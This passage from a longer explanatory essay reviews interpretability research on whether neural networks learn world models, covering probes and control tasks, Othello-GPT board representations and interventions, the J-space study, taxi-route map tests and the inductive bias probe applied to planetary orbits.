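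2. Train a classifier to predict the part of speech from *h* alone. The simplest is softmax(*Wh* + *b*). *W* holds one row of weights for each possible answer and *b* holds one constant for each, so *Wh* + *b* is a list of scores. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
3. Test the classifier on activations from new text.

The network's weights stay fixed throughout. This probe is linear because each score is a weighted sum of the activations, as in the last layer that Kirichenko and colleagues retrained on Waterbirds. A nonlinear probe has its own hidden layer, so it can compute combinations that no weighted sum can express.

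A high probe score doesn't by itself show that the network has identified the property being probed. For example, a sentence determines which of its words are nouns, so a powerful enough probe could work out the nouns from activations that merely preserve the sentence.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language network from 2018, for parts of speech. They then created a *control task* by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "cat" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. ELMo can't have learned these random labels, so a probe that predicts them must have recognised each word and memorised its label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random ones (a different quantity from the selectivity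 in the car wash tests).

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good at the real task, but the large nonlinear probe is almost as good at the meaningless task. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the network. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may only mean that words are easier to identify from that layer.

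Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but gets a single label in the control, so the control tests memorization and hardly resembles language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74% on random labels and so looked unselective, although another test in the same paper had shown the opposite. It suggests that the network's activations can contain information that helps predict the random labels, so the score doesn't depend on the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how much information it takes to describe the labels given the activations, which also accounts for how much effort it takes to extract them.

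A probe is a trained classifier and can take shortcuts, so a good control has to test for the particular shortcut that probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early each one came. The experimenters therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat these controls.

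### A board that nobody described

The best-known use of probes is on Othello-GPT, the small network that persuaded Andrew Ng that language models learn world models. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, even if they were placed much earlier.

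In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the list of previous moves. The network received only the names of squares, such as E3 or D5, and no information about the board, colours or rules. One version was trained on 20 million generated games in which both players chose legal moves at random, and another on about 140,000 human championship games. The move given the highest probability was illegal 0.01% of the time for the first version and 5.17% for the second, compared with 93% for an untrained network.

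Memorising games could not explain the low error. The experimenters picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The network still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the error rate at the layer where the probe was most accurate.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
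|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Generated games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe recovered the board almost perfectly, but the linear one did little better than on an untrained network. Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that she was unimpressed, because the activations might be just a compressed list of the moves. A powerful nonlinear probe could decode that list and compute the board itself.

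The comparison with an untrained network partly answers her objection. The untrained network's activations also preserve some information about the moves, yet the nonlinear probe could not recover an accurate board from them. But the comparison can't rule out that training only organized the list of moves more neatly, which would make the probe's job easier even if the network never computed the board.

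Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of the labels. With discs labeled "black" and "white", linear probes reached only about 75% accuracy. When they changed the labels to "mine" (the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent), a linear probe read the board from the same network with up to 99.6% accuracy.

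Algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let *r* be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let *s* be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when *r* × *s* = +1 and white when it is −1. If the network stores *r* and *s* separately, a linear probe can read either one, but only a nonlinear probe can multiply them to get the disc's color.

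The 75% figure fits this account. On average over a game, about half the squares are empty, so a probe that spotted every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 75% of the time.

Mitchell found this result much more convincing, because a linear probe is too simple to work out an Othello position from a list of moves. She and some collaborators tried to disprove it and failed. The episode also shows that negative results can be misleading, because the network seemed to have no simple code for the board until experimenters described the board from the right point of view.

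### Editing the board

Philosophers have set two conditions for representation. An internal state has to carry information about the world, and it has to affect what the system does. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, separate the two with examples like smoke, which carries information about fire whether or not anyone acts on it. A probe tests only the first condition, so researchers have to intervene on the state to test whether it affects what the system does.

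Li and colleagues took a position from a game, chose a disc, and adjusted the network's activations until the probe classified that disc as the other colour. Then they let the network finish its computation. The altered board has a different set of *N* legal moves. The researchers compared these with the network's *N* most likely moves and counted the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it left out.

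The intervention reduced the network's average number of prediction errors, judged against the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that can't arise in any legal game, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with a much simpler change:

*x*′ = *x* + *αp*.

Here *x* is the activation vector at one layer, *p* is the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and *α* sets the size of the push. They applied the push at every layer. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors, and erasing a disc left 0.02. Claims 1 and 2 are therefore false for Othello-GPT with respect to the board, because the network represents the discs and its predictions depend on that representation.

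Late in the game, the network seems to use a simpler method alongside its internal board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the complete board first became readable with the layer where the legal moves did. From about the middle of the game onwards, the legal moves often came first, and increasingly so as the board filled up. They suggest that because an empty square is more likely to be a legal move late in the game, the network can use a simpler rule based on what surrounds the square. But editing the internal board in late positions still changed the predicted moves correctly, with an average of only 0.112 errors, which suggests that the network was still using the board.

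### Many small rules

None of this shows how the network works out the state of the board. Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* describes a search for the mechanism in mid-2024 by students in a training programme that Nanda had created. They found what looked like a bag of heuristics. One unit in the second layer, for example, follows roughly this rule: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". A disc placed at A4 often captures its neighbours, so the rule is often right. When it's wrong, later layers usually correct it.

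This unit's rule applies only to those squares, whereas a person who understood captures would apply the same rule anywhere on the board. The students found a similar arrangement in the later layers, which compute legal moves from the board. There are 1,036 local patterns of discs that can make a move legal, and 610 units each detected a group of patterns for one particular move almost perfectly. Switching off one of these units usually changed the probability of its move only slightly, as you'd expect if many units contribute to each prediction.

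The students presented this as an interim report and could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm. Mitchell compares the network they describe to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' motions fairly well by adding circles upon circles. She doubts that such a model could adapt to a 10 × 10 board.

Othello-GPT has both a bag of heuristics and a representation of the board. The interventions show that the representation exists and affects the network's output. The heuristics are how the network builds and reads this representation. The network has a good representation of how the board is arranged, and its knowledge of how the board changes consists of many separate rules.

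Editing the board into impossible positions also doesn't show whether the network uses local rules or a compact model. Those positions can't have appeared in training, but a rule about three squares in a row works just as well when the rest of the board is impossible.

The network's design may also make heuristics hard to avoid. A person follows a game by updating the board after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer can't do this, because it would need a layer for every move. The longest game has 60 moves, and Othello-GPT has eight layers. It has to work out the current board from the whole list of moves in a few parallel steps, and many overlapping rules may be a sensible way to do that. So the bag of heuristics is weaker evidence than it seems that learning by prediction generally produces heuristics. A network that could update a board step by step might learn something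 more compact from the same games.

Researchers disagree about how much this differs from human understanding. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that LLMs have several forms of understanding, but that their reliance on parallel mechanisms makes these radically different from ours. Mitchell thinks that people probably use a mixture of abstract models and heuristics too. She guesses that limited memory, limited energy and changing surroundings force people to form abstract models. Othello-GPT, by contrast, had ample capacity to store special cases, and the world it modeled never changed.

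The two versions of Othello-GPT at least loosely fit this guess and Shah's argument about breadth. The board was easier to read from the version trained on random games, which reach a much wider range of positions than expert games, including strange ones. But that version was also trained on more than a hundred times as many games, so the comparison can't separate the effect of breadth from that of quantity.

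In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the test with seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, which they trained to predict Othello moves. They mainly aligned the internal representations of different models without labelled examples, instead of training a classifier on each model. The alignment was up to 99% accurate, and the models' board features were very similar.

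They regard this as considerably stronger evidence that the models learn the board. It shows that the original result wasn't specific to one small network, and because no classifier was trained on board positions, the result is less likely to reflect what a probe learned instead of what the models learned. But if all seven models had learned the same local rules from the same games, rather than the board, their representations would probably match just as well. Interventions on a network's internal representation of the board remain better evidence that the network uses it.

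### Maps of places and times

Othello-GPT learned about a 64-square board from text that described only that board. A language model trained on ordinary text has a much larger world to learn about. Nobody can list that world's complete state, so researchers probe for one aspect of it at a time.

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark probed Llama 2, a language model from Meta, for representations of space and time. Beckmann and Queloz report that linear probes revealed features for longitude and latitude and for particular historical periods. A linear probe for latitude has the form *w* · *h* + *b* and outputs a number rather than a category. If the probe can predict latitude for places it was not trained on, the model's activations contain a direction along which place names are ordered from south to north.

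On the scale Mitchell borrowed from Andreas, this is a map. Learning one from text alone is impressive, although text contains many clues, since people mention neighbouring towns together and write about snow more often in some places than in others. A probe could also estimate latitude fairly well from the country alone, so it matters whether it puts towns within a country in the right order. As with Othello, finding a map in the activations doesn't show that the model uses it to answer which of two cities is further north.

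According to Beckmann and Queloz, Templeton and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages, in indirect descriptions and in pictures. It activated most strongly only for that bridge. When the researchers turned the feature up, the model brought every conversation back to the bridge, and named it when asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

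They had found the feature with a sparse autoencoder, a method that splits activations into many components without anyone specifying in advance what those components should represent. Researchers still disagree about how reliable the method is. Some components fail to generalise beyond the data used to find them, and others may be statistical artefacts. The steering experiment is evidence that the bridge feature is real, but other features need to be tested separately.

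Beckmann and Queloz, like Sutskever, trace what a model represents to its training in prediction. On their account, a model learns the distinctions that help it predict text and no others, so in this sense every feature is relevant to the training task. But the training text is so varied that almost any fact about the world helps to predict some of it. The account therefore implies that a language model will represent a great many things and will still have to pick out the few that bear on a particular question.

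### Information that is present but unused

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of this kind of selection. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds words that a model is in a position to use, even if it never uses them.

Suppose someone slightly changes the activations *h*<sub>*ℓ*</sub> at layer *ℓ*. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activations *h*<sub>final</sub>, at that point in the text and at later ones. For very small changes, a matrix of derivatives describes the effect. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over many positions in a thousand texts:

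*J*<sub>*ℓ*</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>*ℓ*</sub>.

Multiplying new activations by *J*<sub>*ℓ*</sub> and then applying the model's usual conversion from final activations to words gives a ranked list of words. The averaging filters out effects peculiar to one text. The method involves no classifier trained on labelled examples, so the main worry about nonlinear probes doesn't apply.

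They call the part of the activations that these words describe the J-space. It typically holds about 25 active words at a time and accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations, but it has a large effect on some answers. When Claude completes a sentence about the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", the word "spider" appears in the middle layers, though it is in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped the spider component for an ant component, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

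They repeated this kind of swap on 50 questions that depend on an unstated intermediate fact. The answer changed as predicted in 54% of them for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They also tested whether one component could serve several purposes. Replacing France with China changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. This is some evidence of a reusable representation of the kind a world model needs, although the swaps worked much better for countries than for numbers.

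Another of their experiments shows that a readout can be misleading about what a model uses for a task. They gave the model short passages, one of them in Spanish, and set it different tasks. "Spanish" was readable from the activations at similar rates in every task. When they swapped it for "French" in the activations, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted it.

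An experimenter who only probed for "Spanish" would have got the same result in all these tasks and missed the difference between them. The model must have used the language to continue the passage in Spanish, but an experimenter who intervened only during that task might have concluded that it didn't. The information must also exist in some other form that the swap didn't change. So a single failed intervention isn't enough to establish claim 2, that a network represents a feature but doesn't use it.

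Ordinary probes can mix these forms together. For 90 questions that depend on an unstated intermediate fact, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe from the average activations for that fact and split it in two. The part inside the J-space accounted for only about 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they stopped the change from carrying over into the J-space. Most of what the probe picked up therefore had little direct effect on the answer.

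These results come from Anthropic's study of its own models, and the method has clear gaps. It can detect only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, so "spider" and "legs" might appear without any sign of whose legs they are. The experimenters can't make sense of some readouts.

### Probing for relevance

Even when a complete state of the world can be read from a network's activations, the network may not distinguish the parts that matter. In Othello-GPT, all 64 squares are readable, but the legality of any one move depends on only a few. Li and colleagues tested whether the network makes this distinction by editing its representation of each square in turn and measuring how much the probability of its chosen move changed. In the version trained on random games, the squares that made the move legal had large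 effects, and almost all the others had smaller ones.

In the version trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too. That makes sense, because experts choose moves for strategic reasons that depend on the whole board. The two networks learned the same game but different tasks, so they differed in which squares were relevant. The experimenters show this with example positions and don't give an overall score, but it is unusually direct evidence that a network can learn to ignore most of what it represents. The random games made this fairly easy to learn, because the same rule decides which squares affect a move's legality in every game.

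What matters in a text changes with the question, so a language model has to select it each time. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model identical passages preceded by different questions. When asked for the next word, the model produced an adjective where the grammar called for one, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the J-space. That word did appear when the model was asked for the next word's part of speech. In a similar test, the model broke its own lines of text at about the right width without any number appearing in the J-space, but numbers appeared when a question required the line length.

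So the question affects which information a model brings into the J-space, even when the passage stays the same. This is the closest this line of work comes to measuring relevance. In these tests, however, the question more or less names what to look for. The spider example is harder because the question doesn't name the animal, but it has no tempting wrong answer. The car wash question doesn't name what matters and also has a tempting wrong answer. Gurnee and colleagues haven't identified the mechanism that brings information into the J-space, so their results don't predict what would happen with that question.

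They also found that the selection is imperfect. When they told a model to ignore a concept while it copied an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared in the J-space less often than when they told it to concentrate on the concept, but more often than when they hadn't mentioned it. Just mentioning a concept could make it appear almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. This may partly explain why a model can use an irrelevant remark about small kiwis in a calculation, though nobody has shown the connection.

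A more direct experiment would train a probe on relevance itself. Experimenters could put the same sentence into many problems, only some of which need it, and train the probe to predict from the model's activations whether the answer depends on the sentence. They would then test the probe on new kinds of problem and push the activations towards "irrelevant" to see whether the model stops using the sentence. Few if any published studies seem to do all of this.

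The choice of training cases would matter a great deal, because a probe can fail outside its own training distribution even if the network doesn't. In the two-cue calculation with cows and camels, a probe for "cow" trained on photographs from the first region would rely on the background and fail in the second region, even if the network represented the animal's shape perfectly well. Similarly, if most of the irrelevant sentences in the training problems mentioned a neighbour, a probe for relevance might learn to detect mentions of neighbours instead.

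Some researchers study relevance through behaviour instead. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLMs have "mental" models*, gave LLMs pulley systems drawn in code and asked how much each system multiplied the force applied to it. The models' estimates matched the exact answer only slightly more often than expected by chance, but they correlated with it. The estimates depended on the number of ropes and pulleys but not on the rope's diameter or the ceiling's height, which are irrelevant to the answer.

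In a second test, the models picked a working system over a set of unconnected parts 84% of the time, yet they described both as connected in their explanations. Robertson and Wolff infer that the models have an internal model that their explanations only partly reflect. They may be right, but they examined no activations, and a rule such as "count the ropes that seem to hold up the weight" might produce similar answers. Despite its name, the *inductive bias probe* also examines behaviour rather than activations. It tests what a trained model does when it has to learn something new.

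## Whether a learned model carries over to new tasks

If a neural network has a world model, it should be able to reuse that model for new tasks, since a world model by definition can be used to answer new questions. Someone who has driven around a city for years can likewise find a detour when a street is closed, using the same knowledge they use for their usual route. Researchers can test for a world model by keeping the world the same and changing the network's task.

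### Taxi routes and detours

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each example gave a start, a destination and the turns between them as compass directions, such as "N, NW, E". Every training route followed the real street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but the transformers never saw the map itself.

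The start and end points came from real taxi rides, but the experimenters generated the turns between them in three ways. One training set used the shortest route. Another varied the street lengths at random, to approximate the effect of traffic, and used the shortest route each time. The third used random walks.

All the networks had learned the city well by the usual measures. When given new pairs of starting points and destinations, they produced valid routes 96–99% of the time, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection from their activations with more than 90% accuracy.

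Legal turns are weak evidence, though. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full. They therefore designed two tests that go beyond the next turn. In both, the state is the current intersection and the destination, and a network "accepts" a continuation if it gives each turn a probability above 1%.

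- The *compression* test uses two routes that arrive in the same state. Any turns that can legally follow one route can also follow the other, so a network with an accurate map should accept the same continuations after both.
- The *distinction* test uses two routes that arrive in different states. Suppose a driver at one intersection can go north and then east, while a driver at the other can go north but then finds no street to the east. "North, then east" tells the two apart, though "north" alone doesn't. Recall is the share of such continuations that the network accepts after the right route and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the continuations it treats differently that really do tell the states apart.

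They also tested detours, by replacing some of a network's turns with random legal ones and letting it carry on from there.

| Training routes | Number of routes | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | 31 million | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
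| Random walks | 91 million | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 74% |

A perfect map would score 1 or 100% throughout. Replacing one turn in a hundred cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 69% for the network trained on shortest routes.

Vafa and colleagues then drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. They started from the real intersections and added a false street only when a route required one. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. A map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one, so the number of errors alone doesn't explain how distorted the network's map was.

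The three training sets also help to separate the effect of the data's breadth from that of its quantity, which the Othello networks could not do. The network trained on noisy routes had about ten times as many examples as the one trained on plain shortest routes and was 17 times larger, yet its scores were barely different. The network trained on random walks was the same size as the noisy-route network and had only three times as many examples, but its scores were much higher. Shortest routes show where a sensible driver turns but almost never what happens after a wrong turn. These results are some of the best support for Shah's argument that breadth is what matters.

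The same tests gave a similar result for Othello. The network trained on randomly generated games did well on both tests and handled detours, while the one trained on championship games did poorly on both and failed at the first detour.

Vafa and colleagues also tested eight LLMs on puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating, but it scored only 0.21 for compression. When two sets of clues allowed the same seatings, it often gave different answers about which further statements were possible. The other models scored between 0.08 and 0.53. Without human scores, it is hard to know how unusual these scores are, since people also find it harder to keep track of several possible seatings than to solve a puzzle with only one.

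### An accurate map, but a lost taxi

The taxi tests measure only the turns that a network outputs, so a bad score could come from an inaccurate internal map or from the network losing track of its position on an accurate one. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the large random-walk network to find out which was the cause.

They found a distinct feature for nearly every intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, they could correctly read the taxi's position from the activations at least 90% of the time. To check that the network uses these features, they subtracted the feature for the taxi's real intersection and added the feature for another one, from which a different turn led to the destination. In 200 such tests, the network chose the right turn for the added intersection 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they added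 the feature of a random intersection.

Probes could also recover the streets from the network. Each compass direction had its own probe, which predicted the intersection a turn would lead to. The probes were right for 89% of legal turns at intersections left out of their training. The network also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, which encodes the direction of the destination. With it removed, the network still made legal turns but had much more difficulty reaching distant destinations.

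The network represents more than 4,500 intersection features in a space of about 244 dimensions, so the features overlap. The signal for the true intersection is usually strong enough to outweigh the interference, but it weakens when a ride has already gone on for a long time and the destination is still far away. The network then sometimes outputs a turn that would be legal at some other intersection. The routes used to build the strange map had a median distance of 32 moves between start and destination, while training rides started about nine moves from their goal.

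The compression test seems to measure how difficult the rest of the ride is more than whether the network recognizes that two routes have met. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The network had the correct intersection for both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the routes the same but moved the destination further away, compression fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

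When the experimenters strengthened the signal for the true position throughout each ride, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and the success rate on rides with detours rose from 63% to 72%. The loss of position information clearly causes part of the network's failure, but a large part remained after this change.

Vafa and colleagues' claim that the network was very far from recovering the street map now looks wrong for the random-walk network, although its directions are as unreliable as they reported. The claim holds up well for the networks trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could read only 13% of intersections to the same standard in the network trained on plain shortest routes, and 17% in the one trained on noisy ones.

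Changing the training also helps. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a network on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. It scored 0.65 for compression, and 85% of its routes were valid with 75% detours. They then added a second training task, which was to make the network's next internal state predictable from its current state and the next turn. This resembles LeCun's JEPA, which also predicts representations. The compression score rose to 0.71 and the share of valid routes to 95%, and the implied map had far fewer false streets.

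But a network they trained to predict several turns ahead, with no task about internal states, also reached 95% on detours while scoring only 0.64 for compression, so handling detours evidently doesn't require a high compression score. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that related methods also help on the shortest-route data, although it tested them with detours on only 1% of turns.

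### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how a network generalizes when it learns a new task. A small dataset leaves gaps, and a learner with a world model should use that model to fill them. Someone who learns that a particular Othello position is worth a prize will expect the same prize for any other order of moves that leads to that board.

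The *inductive bias probe* turns this into a test. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Propose a world model, meaning a rule that gives the state of the world for every input. In Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the board.
2. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, so that all inputs leading to the same state share a label. Put 100 labeled inputs into a small dataset.
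3. Fine-tune a copy of the trained network on this dataset, which means continuing its training on the new labels.
4. Record the copy's predictions for inputs outside the dataset.
5. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all, starting from the original network each time.

A small dataset doesn't settle the right label for a state it leaves out. The probe therefore checks whether the predictions form a pattern that the world model allows. Write *m*<sub>*D*</sub>(*x*) for the prediction on input *x* after fine-tuning on dataset *D*. Then:

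R-IB = the probability that *m*<sub>*D*</sub>(*x*) = *m*<sub>*D*</sub>(*x*′) when *x* and *x*′ lead to the same state.

D-IB = 1 − the probability that *m*<sub>*D*</sub>(*x*) = *m*<sub>*D*</sub>(*x*′) when *x* and *x*′ lead to different states.

The names stand for the inductive bias towards *respecting* state and towards *distinguishing* state. For example, suppose inputs *a* and *b* lead to one state, and *c* and *d* to another. After three fittings, the predictions are:

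| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fitting 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitting 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The members of two pairs, *ab* and *cd*, share a state, which gives six comparisons over three fittings. The predictions agree in all of them except *ab* in fitting 2, so R-IB = 5/6. The members of the other four pairs (*ac*, *ad*, *bc* and *bd*) have different states, which gives 12 comparisons. The predictions agree for none of these pairs in fitting 1, two in fitting 2 and all four in fitting 3, so D-IB = 1 − 6/12 = 1/2.

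A network can easily score well on one measure alone. A network that predicts 0 for everything has a perfect R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0. A network that treats every list of moves as unique can tell different boards apart, but it will often give different answers for lists that lead to the same board, which lowers its R-IB.

The D-IB of 1/2 in this example is what even a perfect learner would average, because random labels give two states the same label half the time. Fitting 3 is consistent with the world model if both states happened to have the label 0. Only fitting 2 violates the world model, because it gives different answers for *a* and *b*, which are the same situation. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

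### A line of five squares, and Othello again

The probe was applied to Othello and to a very simple world in which an agent moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of up to five squares. The state in the simple world is the agent's position. The networks included transformers, LSTMs (an older design that updates a fixed-size memory after each step) and Mamba-2, a newer design that also carries a memory forward. After training, all three made top predictions that were always legal on the line and legal more than 99% of the time in Othello.

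| | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer without earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The networks with a running memory did better than the transformer on the line, as one might expect if a state is easier to learn when the network updates it step by step. This advantage did not carry over to Othello, where the LSTM had a lower R-IB than the transformer.

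The transformer in the last row started from random weights and had never seen Othello before fine-tuning. Surprisingly, the transformer first trained on 20 million games was no better at treating identical boards alike, and it was worse at telling different boards apart. Yet interventions had shown that a transformer trained on such games represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves.

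Part of the explanation is that the networks relied on which next moves were legal instead of on the board itself. Two different boards can allow the same next moves. The trained transformer scored 0.46 for telling such boards apart, compared with 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves.

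That grouping keeps the details that matter for predicting the next legal move and drops the rest. The network had learned which details were relevant to its training task, but the new task depended on other details. A person who had learned Othello would probably have kept the whole board in mind, because people expect to use what they learn for other things.

A network that groups states by their legal moves can still distinguish the individual states. Beckmann and colleagues found both in the taxi network. It had a separate feature for almost every intersection, and intersections with the same legal turns tended to have similar features. They argue that this similarity helps, because when the network mistakes one intersection for a similar one, its next turn is usually still legal.

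The probe's random labels are also a harsh test because each board's label is unrelated to every other's, so knowing that two boards differ by one disc doesn't help. Vafa and colleagues also tried more natural tasks, where the earlier training helped a lot. The trained transformer correctly identified which player had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the one without earlier training. For identifying which half of the board held more of Black's discs, the trained transformer was right 97% of the time and the other 86%.

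They report that networks with better probe scores also tended to do better on these natural tasks, which is some evidence that the probe measures something useful. But the trained transformer did much better than the untrained one despite having a lower D-IB, so a network can score poorly on the probe and still carry something over to new tasks.

### Planets without gravity

The probe is best known for its use on planetary orbits. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that planets follow ellipses, which let him predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to tides, comets and falling apples. Under this law, the force between a planet of mass *m*₁ and a star of mass *m*₂ at distance *r* is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*². Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that could predict orbits, as Kepler could, would also learn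 Newton's law.

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' coordinates at regular intervals, which produced 20 billion tokens of training data. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On new solar systems its *R*² was above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 1/6,000 of the error from repeating the planet's last position.

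For outputs that vary continuously, exact agreement is too strict a test, so the probe measures how far apart the predictions for two inputs are, averaged over many fittings. It compares this distance with that of an "oracle" that receives the true masses, velocities and relative positions. If the network generalized from the same information, its predictions for two inputs would be similar when the oracle's were. But the network often gave similar predictions for very different states, and its predictions for nearly identical states often differed.

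Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict the force itself. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 solar systems and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not include distance, and another was *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). Symbolic regression on the oracle's predictions recovered Newton's law all five times.

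The paper concludes that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That may read too much into the formulas, because all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, and symbolic regression returns a formula even when no short one fits. Five poor approximations to a single messy function would also look like five different laws. The formulas still show that the network's predictions do not follow Newton's law or any other simple law.

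Another difficulty is that the oracle received the masses and the transformer did not. A light planet and a heavy one follow almost exactly the same orbit around a much heavier star, so a planet's mass is nearly impossible to infer from the coordinates, but the force is proportional to it. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two labeled points from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move, and the formula was still wrong (*F* ∝ *m*₁/*e*<sup>*r*</sup>). In the test on our solar system, they scaled the forces so that the planet's mass no longer mattered, and the predictions were still poor. The missing masses therefore weaken the evidence from the five formulas but don't explain the whole failure.

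### Small networks and narrow data

A network trained only on the coordinates of orbits is in a much worse position than Newton, who also had experiments with falling and colliding objects and wanted an explanation that covered them all. The network only had to continue the orbits, and Kepler's ellipses are enough for that. Its training included no interventions on the planets or changes to the law of motion, so the theorems of Richens and his colleagues give no reason to expect a causal model either.

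LLMs' training data includes text about Newton's laws, so Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet in each of five solar systems, along with the true size of the force at ten of those points, and had to predict it at the others. The prompt mentioned the planet and its sun but did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and the formulas that fitted them were simpler than the small transformer's but still wrong.

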